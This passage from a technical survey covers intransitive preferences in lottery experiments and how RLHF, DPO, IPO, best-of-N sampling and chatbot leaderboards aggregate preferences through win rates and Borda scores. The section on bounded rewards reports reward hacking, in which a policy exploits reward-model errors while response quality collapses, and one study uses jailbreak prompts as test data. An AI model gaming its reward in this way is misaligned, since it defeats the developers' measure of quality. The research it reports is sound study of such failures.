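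The design followed the Steinhaus–Trybula pattern, but Z usually had the highest average and Y the lowest. In the triple with the most cycles, X paid 15, 15 or 3, Y paid 10, and Z paid 27, 5 or 5. X beats Y with probability 2/3, Y beats Z with probability 2/3, and Z beats X with probability 5/9. Someone who picks the more likely winner in each pair should therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

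The table shows five of the triples. The cycle rate covers both rounds, and the next two columns show the number of students who gave the same cycle twice. The last column comes from *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020).

| Triple | X | Y | Z | Cycle rate | Repeated probable-winner cycle | Repeated opposite cycle | Estimated share with opposite cycle |
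|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12, 12, 2 | 8 | 20, 4, 4 | 27.5% | 7 | 5 | 9% |
| 4 | 15, 15, 3 | 10 | 27, 5, 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 26 | 51% |
| 7 | 9, 9, 3 | 6 | 16, 4, 4 | 29.5% | 0 | 12 | 34% |
| 9 (control) | 12, 12, 0 | 7 | 28, 0, 0 | 6% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 14, 14, 2 | 8 | 21, 6, 6 | 26.5% | 0 | 17 | 38% |

Excluding the control, 26.5% of the answer patterns were cycles. That figure alone is weak evidence, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, so tossing a coin for every choice would produce one 25% of the time. The repetitions are better evidence, since coin-tossing would lead fewer than two students in a hundred to give a particular cycle twice, but 26 did so in triple 4. Butler and Pogrebna also found that the more consistent half of the students gave more cycles than the rest, 6.2 out of a possible 20 against 4.6. If errors caused the cycles, the less consistent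 students should have given more.

Birnbaum objected to some of their other tests, which used the proportion of the group that chose each option. If a third of the students rank the lotteries X, Y, Z, a third Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, the group's choices form a cycle although nobody's preferences do. Birnbaum's model avoids this problem by estimating how many students truly hold each of the eight patterns. It assumes that each student's preferences stay the same in both rounds and that each of the three choices has its own error rate, which it estimates from how often students change their answers.

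A version of the model without cycles fitted significantly worse in eight of the 11 triples. But Birnbaum found convincing evidence of a substantial cycle in only three, triples 4, 7 and 10, and all three ran opposite to the most-probable-winner rule. Averaged over all the triples, an estimated 18% of students had preferences that followed the opposite cycle. A cycle in the rule's direction was significant only in triples 3 and 8, and the rule doesn't imply a cycle in triple 8.

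The estimate for triple 4 is the least reliable. In that triple, 33 students gave the opposite cycle in the first round but not the second, while only 13 changed in the other direction. Under the model these numbers should be about equal, so it fits this triple badly. Ranking all three lotteries between the rounds may have led some students to reconsider. The model fits triples 7 and 10 well, so the case for real cycles doesn't depend on triple 4.

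Butler accepted that the opposite cycles have better support, and explained that the study had not predicted a direction. The lotteries also resembled those in earlier experiments where people tended to cycle the opposite way. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) caution that a low rate of cycles doesn't prove that preferences are transitive, because people who choose by random sampling, without any stable preferences, would also produce few cycles.

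The three-way rankings also contradict the most-probable-winner rule. In triple 4, X has the best chance of paying the most, at 4/9, followed by Z at 3/9 and Y at 2/9. Yet the students ranked Y, the certain amount, first 48.5% of the time. They chose Z over Y 129 times in pairs, but reversed 97 of those choices when X was also available.

These results count against the rule as a general account of how people choose between sums of money, but they don't settle whether people use it in narrower cases. Blavatskyy proposed it as a rule of thumb for lotteries with equal or similar averages, while Butler and Pogrebna deliberately chose triples whose averages differed.

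Regret could explain the opposite cycles, but only if the students compared the lotteries position by position, as if 15 and 27 would come up together. Birnbaum shows that a flexible version of regret theory can then produce the cycle in triple 4, but not if it treats the draws as independent, which they were. The prizes apparently always appeared in the same positions, so the experiment could not show whether the students compared them this way. Shuffling the positions would test this, because it would change the position-by-position comparisons without changing the odds.

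## Training a model to win against a fixed opponent

Choosing the likelier winner of each pair can produce cycles because the opponent changes from one comparison to the next. Developers can avoid this by training a language model against one fixed opponent. Each response then has a single number, its average win probability against that opponent, which training can aim to raise. RLHF, which raises average reward, belongs to the same family of objectives if the Bradley–Terry model holds. These objectives differ in how much they reward turning a likely win into a near-certain one.

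### A family of objectives

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced the family. Let P(y, y′) be the probability that a judge prefers response y to response y′ for a given prompt. The policy π produces y, the fixed opponent μ produces y′, and training maximizes

average of h(P(y, y′)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

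The function h is increasing, and it stretches some differences in probability while compressing others. The opponent is often the reference policy π₀, but it can be any fixed model.

The optimal policy has a closed form. Let g(y) be the average of h(P(y, y′)) over the opponent's responses. Then

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(g(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for g(y) and substituting the result turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the KL term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*.

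Two choices of h matter most:

- **The logit**, h(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the logit of P(y, y′) is r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over the opponent subtracts the same constant from every response, so the objective is average reward, as in RLHF. The optimal policy is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).
- **The identity**, h(p) = p. The objective is then the plain win rate, and the optimal policy is proportional to π₀(y) exp(W(y, μ)/β), where W(y, μ) is the win probability of y against the opponent. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call this identity preference optimization, or IPO.

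Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds and the opponent always gives a response with reward 0. Raising a response's reward from −2 to 2 raises its win rate from 0.119 to 0.881, a gain of 0.762. Raising it from 2 to 6 adds only 0.117, because the response already wins most of the time. The two improvements count equally under RLHF, since each adds 4 to the reward. The fixed opponent is a benchmark, so the win rate is a utility function of the reward that flattens out at both ends.

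The opponent's strength determines which improvements in reward raise the win rate most. Against an opponent with reward 4, improving from reward 2 to 6 would raise the win rate by 0.762.

### When every h agrees

Zhang and Ranganath prove that under the Bradley–Terry model, every increasing h has the same optimal policies if there is no KL penalty. A response with a higher reward is more likely to beat any given opponent response, and an increasing h preserves that order. The highest-reward responses therefore score highest for every such h and against every opponent, so a policy is optimal exactly when it gives only those responses to each prompt.

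If rewards are finite, there is no penalty, and the model is flexible enough to give the best response to every prompt, it makes no difference whether developers maximize average reward or win rate. In practice, the choice can matter in three ways.

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy depends on how much better one response is than another, and h determines how to measure this. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give responses with rewards −2, 2 and 6, and the opponent's reward is again 0. Different choices of h put g on different scales, so the same β doesn't mean the same strength of penalty. The table therefore uses β = 0.525 for average reward and β = 0.1 for win rate. With these values, both optimal policies are about 2,030 times as likely to give the response with reward 2 as the one with reward −2.

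| Reward | Win rate | Optimal probability for average reward | Optimal probability for win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | under 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.05% | 23.7% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 99.95% | 76.3% |

Both policies almost never give the worst response, but the win-rate policy gives the middle response almost a quarter of the time because moving further from the reference would add few wins.

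A model with limited capacity may be unable to improve on one prompt without getting worse, or missing an improvement, on another. Suppose training can either raise the reward from 2 to 6 on a poetry prompt or from −1 to 1 on a medical prompt, against an opponent with reward 0 on both. The poetry improvement adds more reward (4 versus 2), but the medical improvement adds more to the win rate (0.462 versus 0.117). Win rate also gives little incentive to fix the worst failures. Raising a reward from −12 to −6 adds only 0.002 to the win rate, because the response loses almost every time either way.

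When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, so that no single reward explains them, different functions of the win probability can favour different responses even without a penalty. Suppose the opponent gives two responses equally often. Response A beats one of them with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.35, while response B beats each with probability 0.7. B has the higher win rate, 0.7 against 0.67, but A has the higher average logit, 1.99 against 0.85, because the logit is so large for a near-certain win. RLHF doesn't maximize the average logit here either, because it first fits one score to each response, and no set of scores can reproduce these preferences.

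The choice of opponent, μ, also starts to matter. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied the policy that maximizes the plain win rate when μ can give any possible response. For every such μ, there are preferences under which one response beats each of the others more than half the time, but the optimal policy doesn't make it the most likely response. They also construct preferences without cycles for which changing μ can move the best response to any position except last in the policy's ranking.

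These reversals cannot happen if preferences are *strongly transitive*. This means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. Chen and colleagues show that under this condition, the win-rate policy never ranks a worse response above a better one, whatever the opponent. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition, but so do many other models of preference.

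### The case for a bounded objective

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object to the logit because it has no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the logit, slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.909. If one response always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then never gives the losing response, however large the KL penalty coefficient β is.

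Small samples make this problem common. If 80% of people prefer one response, three independent comparisons will all favour it 51% of the time. The preference then looks unanimous in the data, and an exact fit would give the other response zero probability, even though one person in five prefers it.

With the plain win rate, the penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, even when one response always wins. Suppose the first of two possible responses always beats the second, and the reference policy and the opponent both choose between them at random. The first response has a win rate of 3/4, because it faces itself half the time and a tie counts as half a win. The second has a win rate of 1/4. The optimal policy gives the first response with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5/β)), which is 0.993 when β is 0.1 and 0.622 when β is 1.

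The problem is most serious for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which has the same optimal policy as RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model but trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that RLHF avoids the worst of it because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO loses this protection. IPO can also train directly on comparisons, but it gives each one a finite target by minimizing the average of

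(log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] − 1/(2β))²

where y₁ is the preferred response and y₂ the other. In a toy experiment with three possible responses and one comparison of each pair, DPO put all the probability on the response that won both its comparisons, for every β they tried. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

The main objection to a bounded objective is that it discards real differences in quality. If the responses with rewards −2, 2 and 6 are evenly spaced in quality, it is a mistake to treat the improvement from 2 to 6 as almost worthless. The KL penalty is supposed to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward, and a larger β or a better reward model might do that without shrinking these differences.

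*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) describes a related problem in training on comparisons. Suppose a model gives the correct order a probability of about 50% for a pair with very different rewards, and 8% for a pair that is almost tied. The usual loss makes a larger update for the near-tie, because the update depends on the error in the probability and not on the difference in reward. The paper proposes giving more weight to pairs with larger reward differences.

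That remedy requires knowing the rewards. When developers have only comparisons, the logit may not measure quality well either. Almost everyone may prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, so a trivial improvement produces a large difference in reward. The objection is therefore strongest when developers have separate evidence about how much the differences matter.

### Difficulties in optimization

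These arguments concern the optimal policy, which training may not reach. Zhang and Ranganath tested this with Pythia-2.8b, a small language model, on two sets of human comparisons. They trained a separate model as the judge, relabelled the data with its preferences, and used it again to measure win rates against the starting model. They could then compare training on estimated preferences with training on the judge's own preferences.

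The experiments used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with h set to the logit, the identity or the logarithm. The table shows some of the win rates, in percent, for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset.

| Source of preferences | h | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward | Logit (RLHF) | 70.5 | 63.9 | 69.4 | 54.6 |
| Fitted reward | Identity | 65.7 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 51.7 |
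| The judge itself | Logit | 42.0 | 55.1 | 50.3 | 48.6 |
| The judge itself | Identity | 65.3 | 66.4 | 68.4 | 45.1 |

The model trained on the judge's own preferences with β = 1 lost to the model it started from. If training found the optimal policies, the win rate for the identity would rise as β fell and never drop below 50%. Estimation error cannot explain this defeat, because the same judge provided both the training signal and the test.

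No choice of h was consistently best across both datasets. How well a run minimized its own training loss predicted its win rate much better than h, β or the source of the preferences did. Zhang and Ranganath count RLHF among the methods that directly optimize a win rate, and they conclude that these methods underperform because they are hard to optimize. The experiments cover one small model and one algorithm, so the shortfall may be larger or smaller for other systems.

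Simpler methods such as DPO and IPO are easier to optimize but have weaker objectives. They can train on a fixed set of comparisons, but a lower loss on those comparisons doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. A model can get better at ranking the responses in the data while becoming more likely to give bad responses that aren't in the data.

Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses is simpler still, since the model only learns to imitate the winner of each pair. If both responses in each pair come from the starting model, Zhang and Ranganath show that perfect imitation would beat that model with probability

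0.5 + 2 × (variance of the responses' win rates)

with the variance averaged over prompts. If the judge ranks all responses consistently and without ties, their win rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance is then 1/12, which gives a win rate of 2/3. Training longer on the same data cannot raise this limit.

### Win rate as a reward

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers a practical argument for bounded rewards. Its method, Preference as Reward, replaces the score an ordinary reward model gives each response with the Bradley–Terry probability that the response beats one from the reference policy. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the method maximizes the plain win rate. It can also average the probability over several reference responses.

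They trained Gemma2-2B, another small model, with PPO and a weak KL penalty. The next table shows results after one pass through the data. Win rates are against the starting model and are adjusted for response length. MT-Bench is a set of test questions on which a judge model scores each answer separately.

| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
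| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% | 5.06 |

When the policy was trained on the raw reward, the reward model's scores kept rising while the quality of the responses collapsed. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward instead of improving its responses. The MT-Bench scores matter because a method that trains for wins has an advantage on tests that count wins.

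Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to stability. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unreliable. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no separate critic. It was also less evident with Qwen3-4B-Base, which didn't collapse when trained on the raw reward. Preference as Reward did little to improve the best version of the model from training. Its main advantage was that developers no longer had to stop training at exactly the right moment. These results support bounding rewards to make training more reliable, but they don't show that large differences in reward are unimportant.

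### Choosing the best of several responses

Developers can also raise the win rate without training the policy. In *best-of-N* sampling, the reference model generates N responses and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. Suppose the opponent is also the reference model, and the scores are correct and never tie. A response's win rate is then its rank u, the share of reference responses that are worse. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response with rank u by N·u^(N−1), which gives an overall win rate of N/(N + 1). Best-of-two therefore wins 2/3 of the time, the same rate as perfect imitation of the preferred responses.

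Ranks make the optimal win-rate policy easy to calculate too. The reference model's responses have ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1 on every prompt, so the constant in the formula for π* is always

Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) builds a training method on this exact constant, which developers would otherwise have to estimate. For β = 0.1, the optimal policy wins 90% of the time, with a KL divergence of 1.30 from the reference. Best-of-9 also wins 90% of the time, with a divergence of 1.31, so it comes close to the best possible trade-off between winning and staying near the reference. However, it has to generate nine responses for each one it returns.

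Real reward models make errors, and a larger N gives those errors more opportunities to do harm. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The average score of the selected answers kept rising with N, but the share of correct answers could peak and then fall.

In theory, how well best-of-N performs depends on the objective. Sriraman and Block (2026) report in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that earlier work found it suboptimal for expected reward, even with a well-chosen N. They prove that it is optimal for win rate if N is well chosen and the reward model rarely misjudges which of two typical responses is better. But they show that this kind of accuracy doesn't guarantee a good expected reward.

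Suppose one response in 1,000 is disastrous, and the reward model gives it the top score but ranks all the others correctly. The model then ranks only 0.2% of pairs incorrectly.

| N | Win rate | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 90% | 9.5% |

Going from 10 to 100 candidates leaves the win rate at about 90%, because better ordinary responses make up for the extra disasters. The drop in expected reward depends on how bad a disaster is, which doesn't affect the win rate. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalizes candidates the reference model is unlikely to produce, and they prove that its win-rate guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of candidates grows.

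Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, instead train a model to do well when it has k attempts and only the best one counts. For tasks with right and wrong answers, they show that this is equivalent to ordinary training with the reward for a correct answer multiplied by

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

where p is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. With k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 on a prompt with a success rate of 10% and 0.004 on one with a success rate of 90%. Training therefore concentrates on harder prompts.

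When answers vary in quality, they use the rank u as the reward. If v is a response's rank among the optimal policy's own responses, that policy makes the response

C + vᵏ/β

times as likely as the reference does, where the constant C makes the probabilities add up to 1. For β = 0.1 and k = 1, the worst response becomes about 2,200 times less likely. For k = 4, it becomes only about half as likely, and the win rate of a single response falls from 90% to 70%. The policy gives up wins on single attempts to keep more variety for repeated ones.

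Matrenok and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on programming problems with this rank reward, then tested it on harder ones. Training with k = 1 usually gave the largest improvement when the model had one attempt, but the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew. Models trained with k = 2 or 4 improved slightly less on one attempt but kept more of their advantage over the starting model when given many attempts.

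## Average win rate and the Borda count

The fixed opponent in training was a single model, but it could also be a random draw from a field of alternatives. An option's *Borda score* is its average win rate against that field. For the three dice that beat each other in a cycle, each die's field is the other two. A beats B with probability 0.417 and C with probability 0.694, so its Borda score is 0.556. B scores 0.500 and C scores 0.444. The ranking by Borda score is therefore A, B, C, even though B usually beats A and C usually beats B.

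Borda scores always give a transitive ranking, because each option gets a single number and ranking by number cannot produce a cycle. If each die also plays against a copy of itself, all three dice face the same set of opponents. A, B and C then score 0.537, 0.500 and 0.463, so their order stays the same.

The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it as a voting method in the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks the options, and an option earns a point for every option below it. Dividing an option's points by the largest possible total gives its average win rate. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last, while three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red gets 7 points out of a possible 10, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins although three of the five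 prefer blue to red, because everyone ranks red above green.

### Why Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda order

Developers who fit Bradley–Terry scores to pooled comparisons get the same ranking, usually without intending to. Suppose raters compare every pair of options equally often, and let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons that a wins against b. The best-fitting scores r maximize the log-likelihood of the raters' choices, which is proportional to

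sum over pairs of p(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + p(b, a) log σ(r(b) − r(a))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The derivative with respect to r(a) is the sum of p(a, b) − σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all the other options b. At the best fit this is zero, so

sum over b of p(a, b) = sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b))

The left side is a's observed wins, and the right side is the number of wins predicted from its score. If a has a higher score than c, the model predicts that a beats c more than half the time and beats each of the other options more often than c does. So a has more predicted wins than c, and therefore more observed wins and a higher Borda score. Options with equal scores have equal Borda scores, so ranking by model score and ranking by Borda score give the same order.

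*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) points out that predicted wins rise with the score for any strictly increasing σ. However, the exact match between observed and predicted win totals depends on σ being logistic.

For the dice, the best-fitting scores are about 0.149 for A, 0 for B and −0.149 for C.

| Result | Observed probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
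| A beats B | 0.417 | 0.537 |
| A beats C | 0.694 | 0.574 |
| B beats C | 0.417 | 0.537 |

A's two probabilities add up to 1.111 in both columns, but the model picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs.

The result also depends on equal sampling. If nobody rolled A against C, the model could fit the other two pairs perfectly by giving C the highest score and A the lowest, which reverses the ranking. When the Bradley–Terry model is true, uneven sampling doesn't change the ranking given enough data, because every set of comparisons that connects the options gives the same scores.

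### Hidden differences between raters

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the reward model in RLHF ranks responses by Borda score when raters differ in ways the model cannot observe. These differences, called *hidden context*, include who the rater is, what instructions they followed and any random error in their judgement. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal sampling and a model that can give each response any score. The result still holds if training penalizes large scores.

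They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose that including this information lowers utility by 1 for 80% of students and raises it by 50 for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 9.2, but responses with the information lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that leave it out.

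Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe the Borda score in terms of percentiles. A response's percentile for a rater is the share of responses it beats, counting ties as half. This percentile replaces the rater's utility, and the Borda score is its average over raters. The percentile is near 0 whether the rater considers the response catastrophic or merely the worst of a good selection. Using percentiles therefore limits the influence of a few people with extreme preferences, but it also gives no extra weight to people with unusually strong needs.

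When hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response's utility, as normally distributed errors of judgement do, the Borda order generally matches the order of average utilities. The Pell Grant case is different because people's needs really differ, and those differences affect one response's utility much more than the other's.

They tested the effect on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. They used *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for one trained on both.

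Their remedy is to predict a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single score. A response that is helpful but harmful should then have a wide distribution. Ranking responses by a very low point in the distribution reduced the rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions. Accuracy at recognizing the more helpful response to ordinary prompts fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

The Borda order also gives raters a reason to lie. In the colour example, if the three people who prefer blue falsely rank red last instead of second, red falls from 7 points to 4, green rises to 5, and blue wins with 6.

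### How the field can change the winner

Suppose ten raters compare a short, a long and a rambling answer to the same prompt. Seven rank them short, long, rambling, and the other three rank them long, rambling, short. We then add a near-copy of the rambling answer, which everyone ranks just below the original.

| Field | Short | Long | Rambling | Near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.15 | – |
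| With the near-copy | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

Adding the near-copy changes the winner from the short answer to the long one, although no rater has changed their mind about either. All ten raters prefer the long answer to the near-copy, but only seven prefer the short answer to it. Adding more copies would increase the long answer's lead.

Changing how often each answer appears has the same effect. If developers draw both answers in each comparison independently from the same distribution, the ranking follows each answer's average win rate against a random draw from that distribution. When all three original answers are equally likely, the short answer scores 0.63 and the long one scores 0.60. When the rambling answer comes up half the time and the others a quarter each, the short answer scores 0.65 and the long one scores 0.70. Collecting more data wouldn't remove this reversal, because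 these are the exact win rates.

This matters for RLHF because language models usually generate the responses and may produce many versions of the same answer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that standard RLHF is sensitive to near-copies and proposes a weighted fit that is robust to them. In the example, halving the weights of the rambling answer and its near-copy would restore the short answer's lead. Developers would still have to decide which answers count as near-copies.

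### Direct preference optimization and average reward

DPO maximizes the same likelihood as reward model training, but with β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) in place of the score r(y). *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that, with unlimited data, the response with the highest Borda score has the largest increase in probability relative to the reference policy. The paper argues that developers should instead maximize the average reward across types of user.

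The two objectives differ even if each type follows its own Bradley–Terry model. Pooled comparisons give the average of the types' win probabilities. Because win probability levels off as reward differences grow, this average generally differs from the win probability that the types' average reward would produce.

In one example, 90% of users give response 1 a reward of 0.5 and response 2 a reward of 1. The other 10% find response 2 offensive and give it a reward of −10, while also giving response 1 a reward of 0.5. Response 2 wins 56% of comparisons, even though its average reward is −0.1 and response 1's is 0.5.

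In another example, three equally common types rate summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it beats each of the others about 50.3% of the time, so it has the highest Borda score.

Shirali and colleagues also tested how much Borda rankings depend on the sampling distribution, which determines how often each answer appears. For 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, they estimated the rewards that different groups of respondents would give each answer, then calculated the rankings under different distributions. Some change in the distribution altered the ranking for 306 questions (about 20%) and the top answer for 136. In half of the affected cases, moving less than 23% of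 the sampling probability was enough.

Developers cannot correct this with a better analysis of anonymous comparisons. Suppose that, instead of the divided population above, everyone gave response 2 a reward 0.24 higher than response 1. Response 2 would again win 56% of comparisons, so the data would look the same, but response 2 would now have the higher average reward. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous data, even with only two responses and two types of user. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved an earlier version of this result for raters who always choose the response they prefer.

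Even limited information about the raters, such as which judgements came from the same person, helps distinguish the two populations. If each person judged the two responses twice, with independent errors, about 22.8% of people in the divided population would choose response 1 both times, compared with 19.3% in the uniform one. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of judgements by the same person to estimate how much rewards vary between users, then apply an approximate correction to DPO. They also prove that most practical learning methods cannot estimate this variation from anonymous data.

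With labels from every type on every pair, developers can learn the policy that is best for average reward. If the types are equally common and each follows the Bradley–Terry model, then

P(all choose y₂) / P(all choose y₁) = exp(sum over types u of rᵤ(y₂) − rᵤ(y₁))

The comparisons on which everyone agrees therefore reveal the total difference in reward, but the method discards those on which people disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any training loss of this direct kind must discard them to find the best policy.

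In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text, training only on unanimous labels raised DPO's agreement with average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. Developers could avoid discarding the other labels by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, but this takes more resources.

Average reward has its own problem, even when developers know who made each comparison. It would make a group that reliably notices a trivial flaw, such as a typo, seem to care about it a great deal.

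### Chatbot leaderboards

Arena, the rating site formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, shows users two anonymous models' answers and asks which is better. It then fits one Bradley–Terry score to each model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the site counts a tie as one win and one loss and counts each decisive vote twice, so a tie is worth half a win.

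If every pair of models met equally often, the leaderboard would rank them by their Borda scores against the other models. In practice, some pairs meet more often than others. The fit adjusts for the strength of each model's opponents, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that a plain win rate would not. But the adjustment is reliable only if a single score per model describes the votes well.

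Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that the better of two closely related models wins more often than their scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%. They attribute this to similar models differing in only a few details, which lets the better one win more consistently. Correcting for this improved the predicted odds but barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The scores are therefore more reliable for ranking models by overall win rate than for predicting a particular match.

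A company can also benefit from entering copies of its own model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li et al., 2026) shows that this works even if all voters have the same preferences and the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Each copy receives its own random set of votes, which gives the company another chance to get lucky. If two companies have equally good models, each has an even chance of coming first, but if one enters a second copy, its chance rises to 2/3.

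More votes would reduce this advantage, though not the effect of the near-copy in the ten-rater example. But margins on Arena are small. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the top model won only 58% of its matches against the model in 20th place. They propose asking each company to rank its own models. When the fitted scores contradict the company's ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores, so a copy that scores high by chance no longer helps.

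*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that strategically choosing which models to enter could raise a model by up to 15 places under the standard Borda count. A variant that weights models by their position in each ranking reduced the maximum to 8.

### Fairness axioms

Social choice theorists judge voting methods by *axioms*, conditions that a reasonable method should satisfy. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

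- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers a to b, the method ranks a above b.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can represent it, the method returns that ranking.

The Borda count satisfies the first axiom but not the second. In the four-answer example, a majority ranks short above long, long above rambling, and rambling above the near-copy, yet the Borda count puts long first.

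Ge and colleagues prove that a *linear* reward model, which scores each response by a weighted sum of its features, can violate both axioms. Suppose 60% of voters weight two features 1 and 3, while the rest weight them −1 and 0. Options a, b and c have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and their near-copies have features (1.99, 1), (0.99, 1) and (−0.01, 0.005).

Every voter prefers c's near-copy to c. But the Bradley–Terry weights must also fit the larger disagreement over a, b and c, and the best weights for that are about 0.27 and 0. With these weights, the near-copy scores slightly below c, which violates Pareto optimality. The error persists because c and its near-copy are so similar that ranking them correctly would hardly improve the fit.

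The theorem covers convex losses in general, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Its practical importance is less clear, because it treats the features as fixed, while developers usually train the network that produces them. A model that could give each response any score would follow the Borda order and therefore satisfy Pareto optimality, but it would still violate pairwise majority consistency.

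Ge and colleagues propose a method that satisfies both axioms, based on the *Copeland score*, the number of alternatives that an option beats by majority vote. The method fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring option that a linear model can place there without violating Pareto optimality. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for linear models that produced fewer violations of the two axioms than Bradley–Terry did.

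*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defends standard RLHF based on how developers collect comparisons. To save money, developers usually have only one person judge each pair of responses. The observed win rate for a pair is then either 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many others it beats. A response that beats all the others, called a Condorcet winner, must rank first because each of the others has lost at least once. If the labels fit a single ranking, the reward model recovers it, so RLHF with one judge per pair also satisfies pairwise majority consistency.

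Having only one rater per pair weakens this defence, because the "majority" is then a single person. In the four-answer example, 70% of raters prefer the short answer to each alternative. If a different randomly chosen rater judges each pair, the short answer wins all three of its comparisons only 34% of the time. The theorem guarantees that the reward model is consistent with the labels, which may not reflect what most people want. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts, which pools the judgements of different raters and brings back the averaging behind the Borda result.

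Xiao and colleagues themselves call RLHF's consistency in practice "largely incidental". For data with several raters per pair, they suggest taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. If the model can give each response any score, this ranks responses by Copeland score and satisfies both of Ge and colleagues' axioms. In the four-answer example, it would put the short answer first. But it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, so it discards even more information about preference strength than the Borda count does. The chatbot for college applicants would still leave out the Pell Grant, because most of its users would vote against including it.

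## Condorcet winners, maximal lotteries and Nash learning

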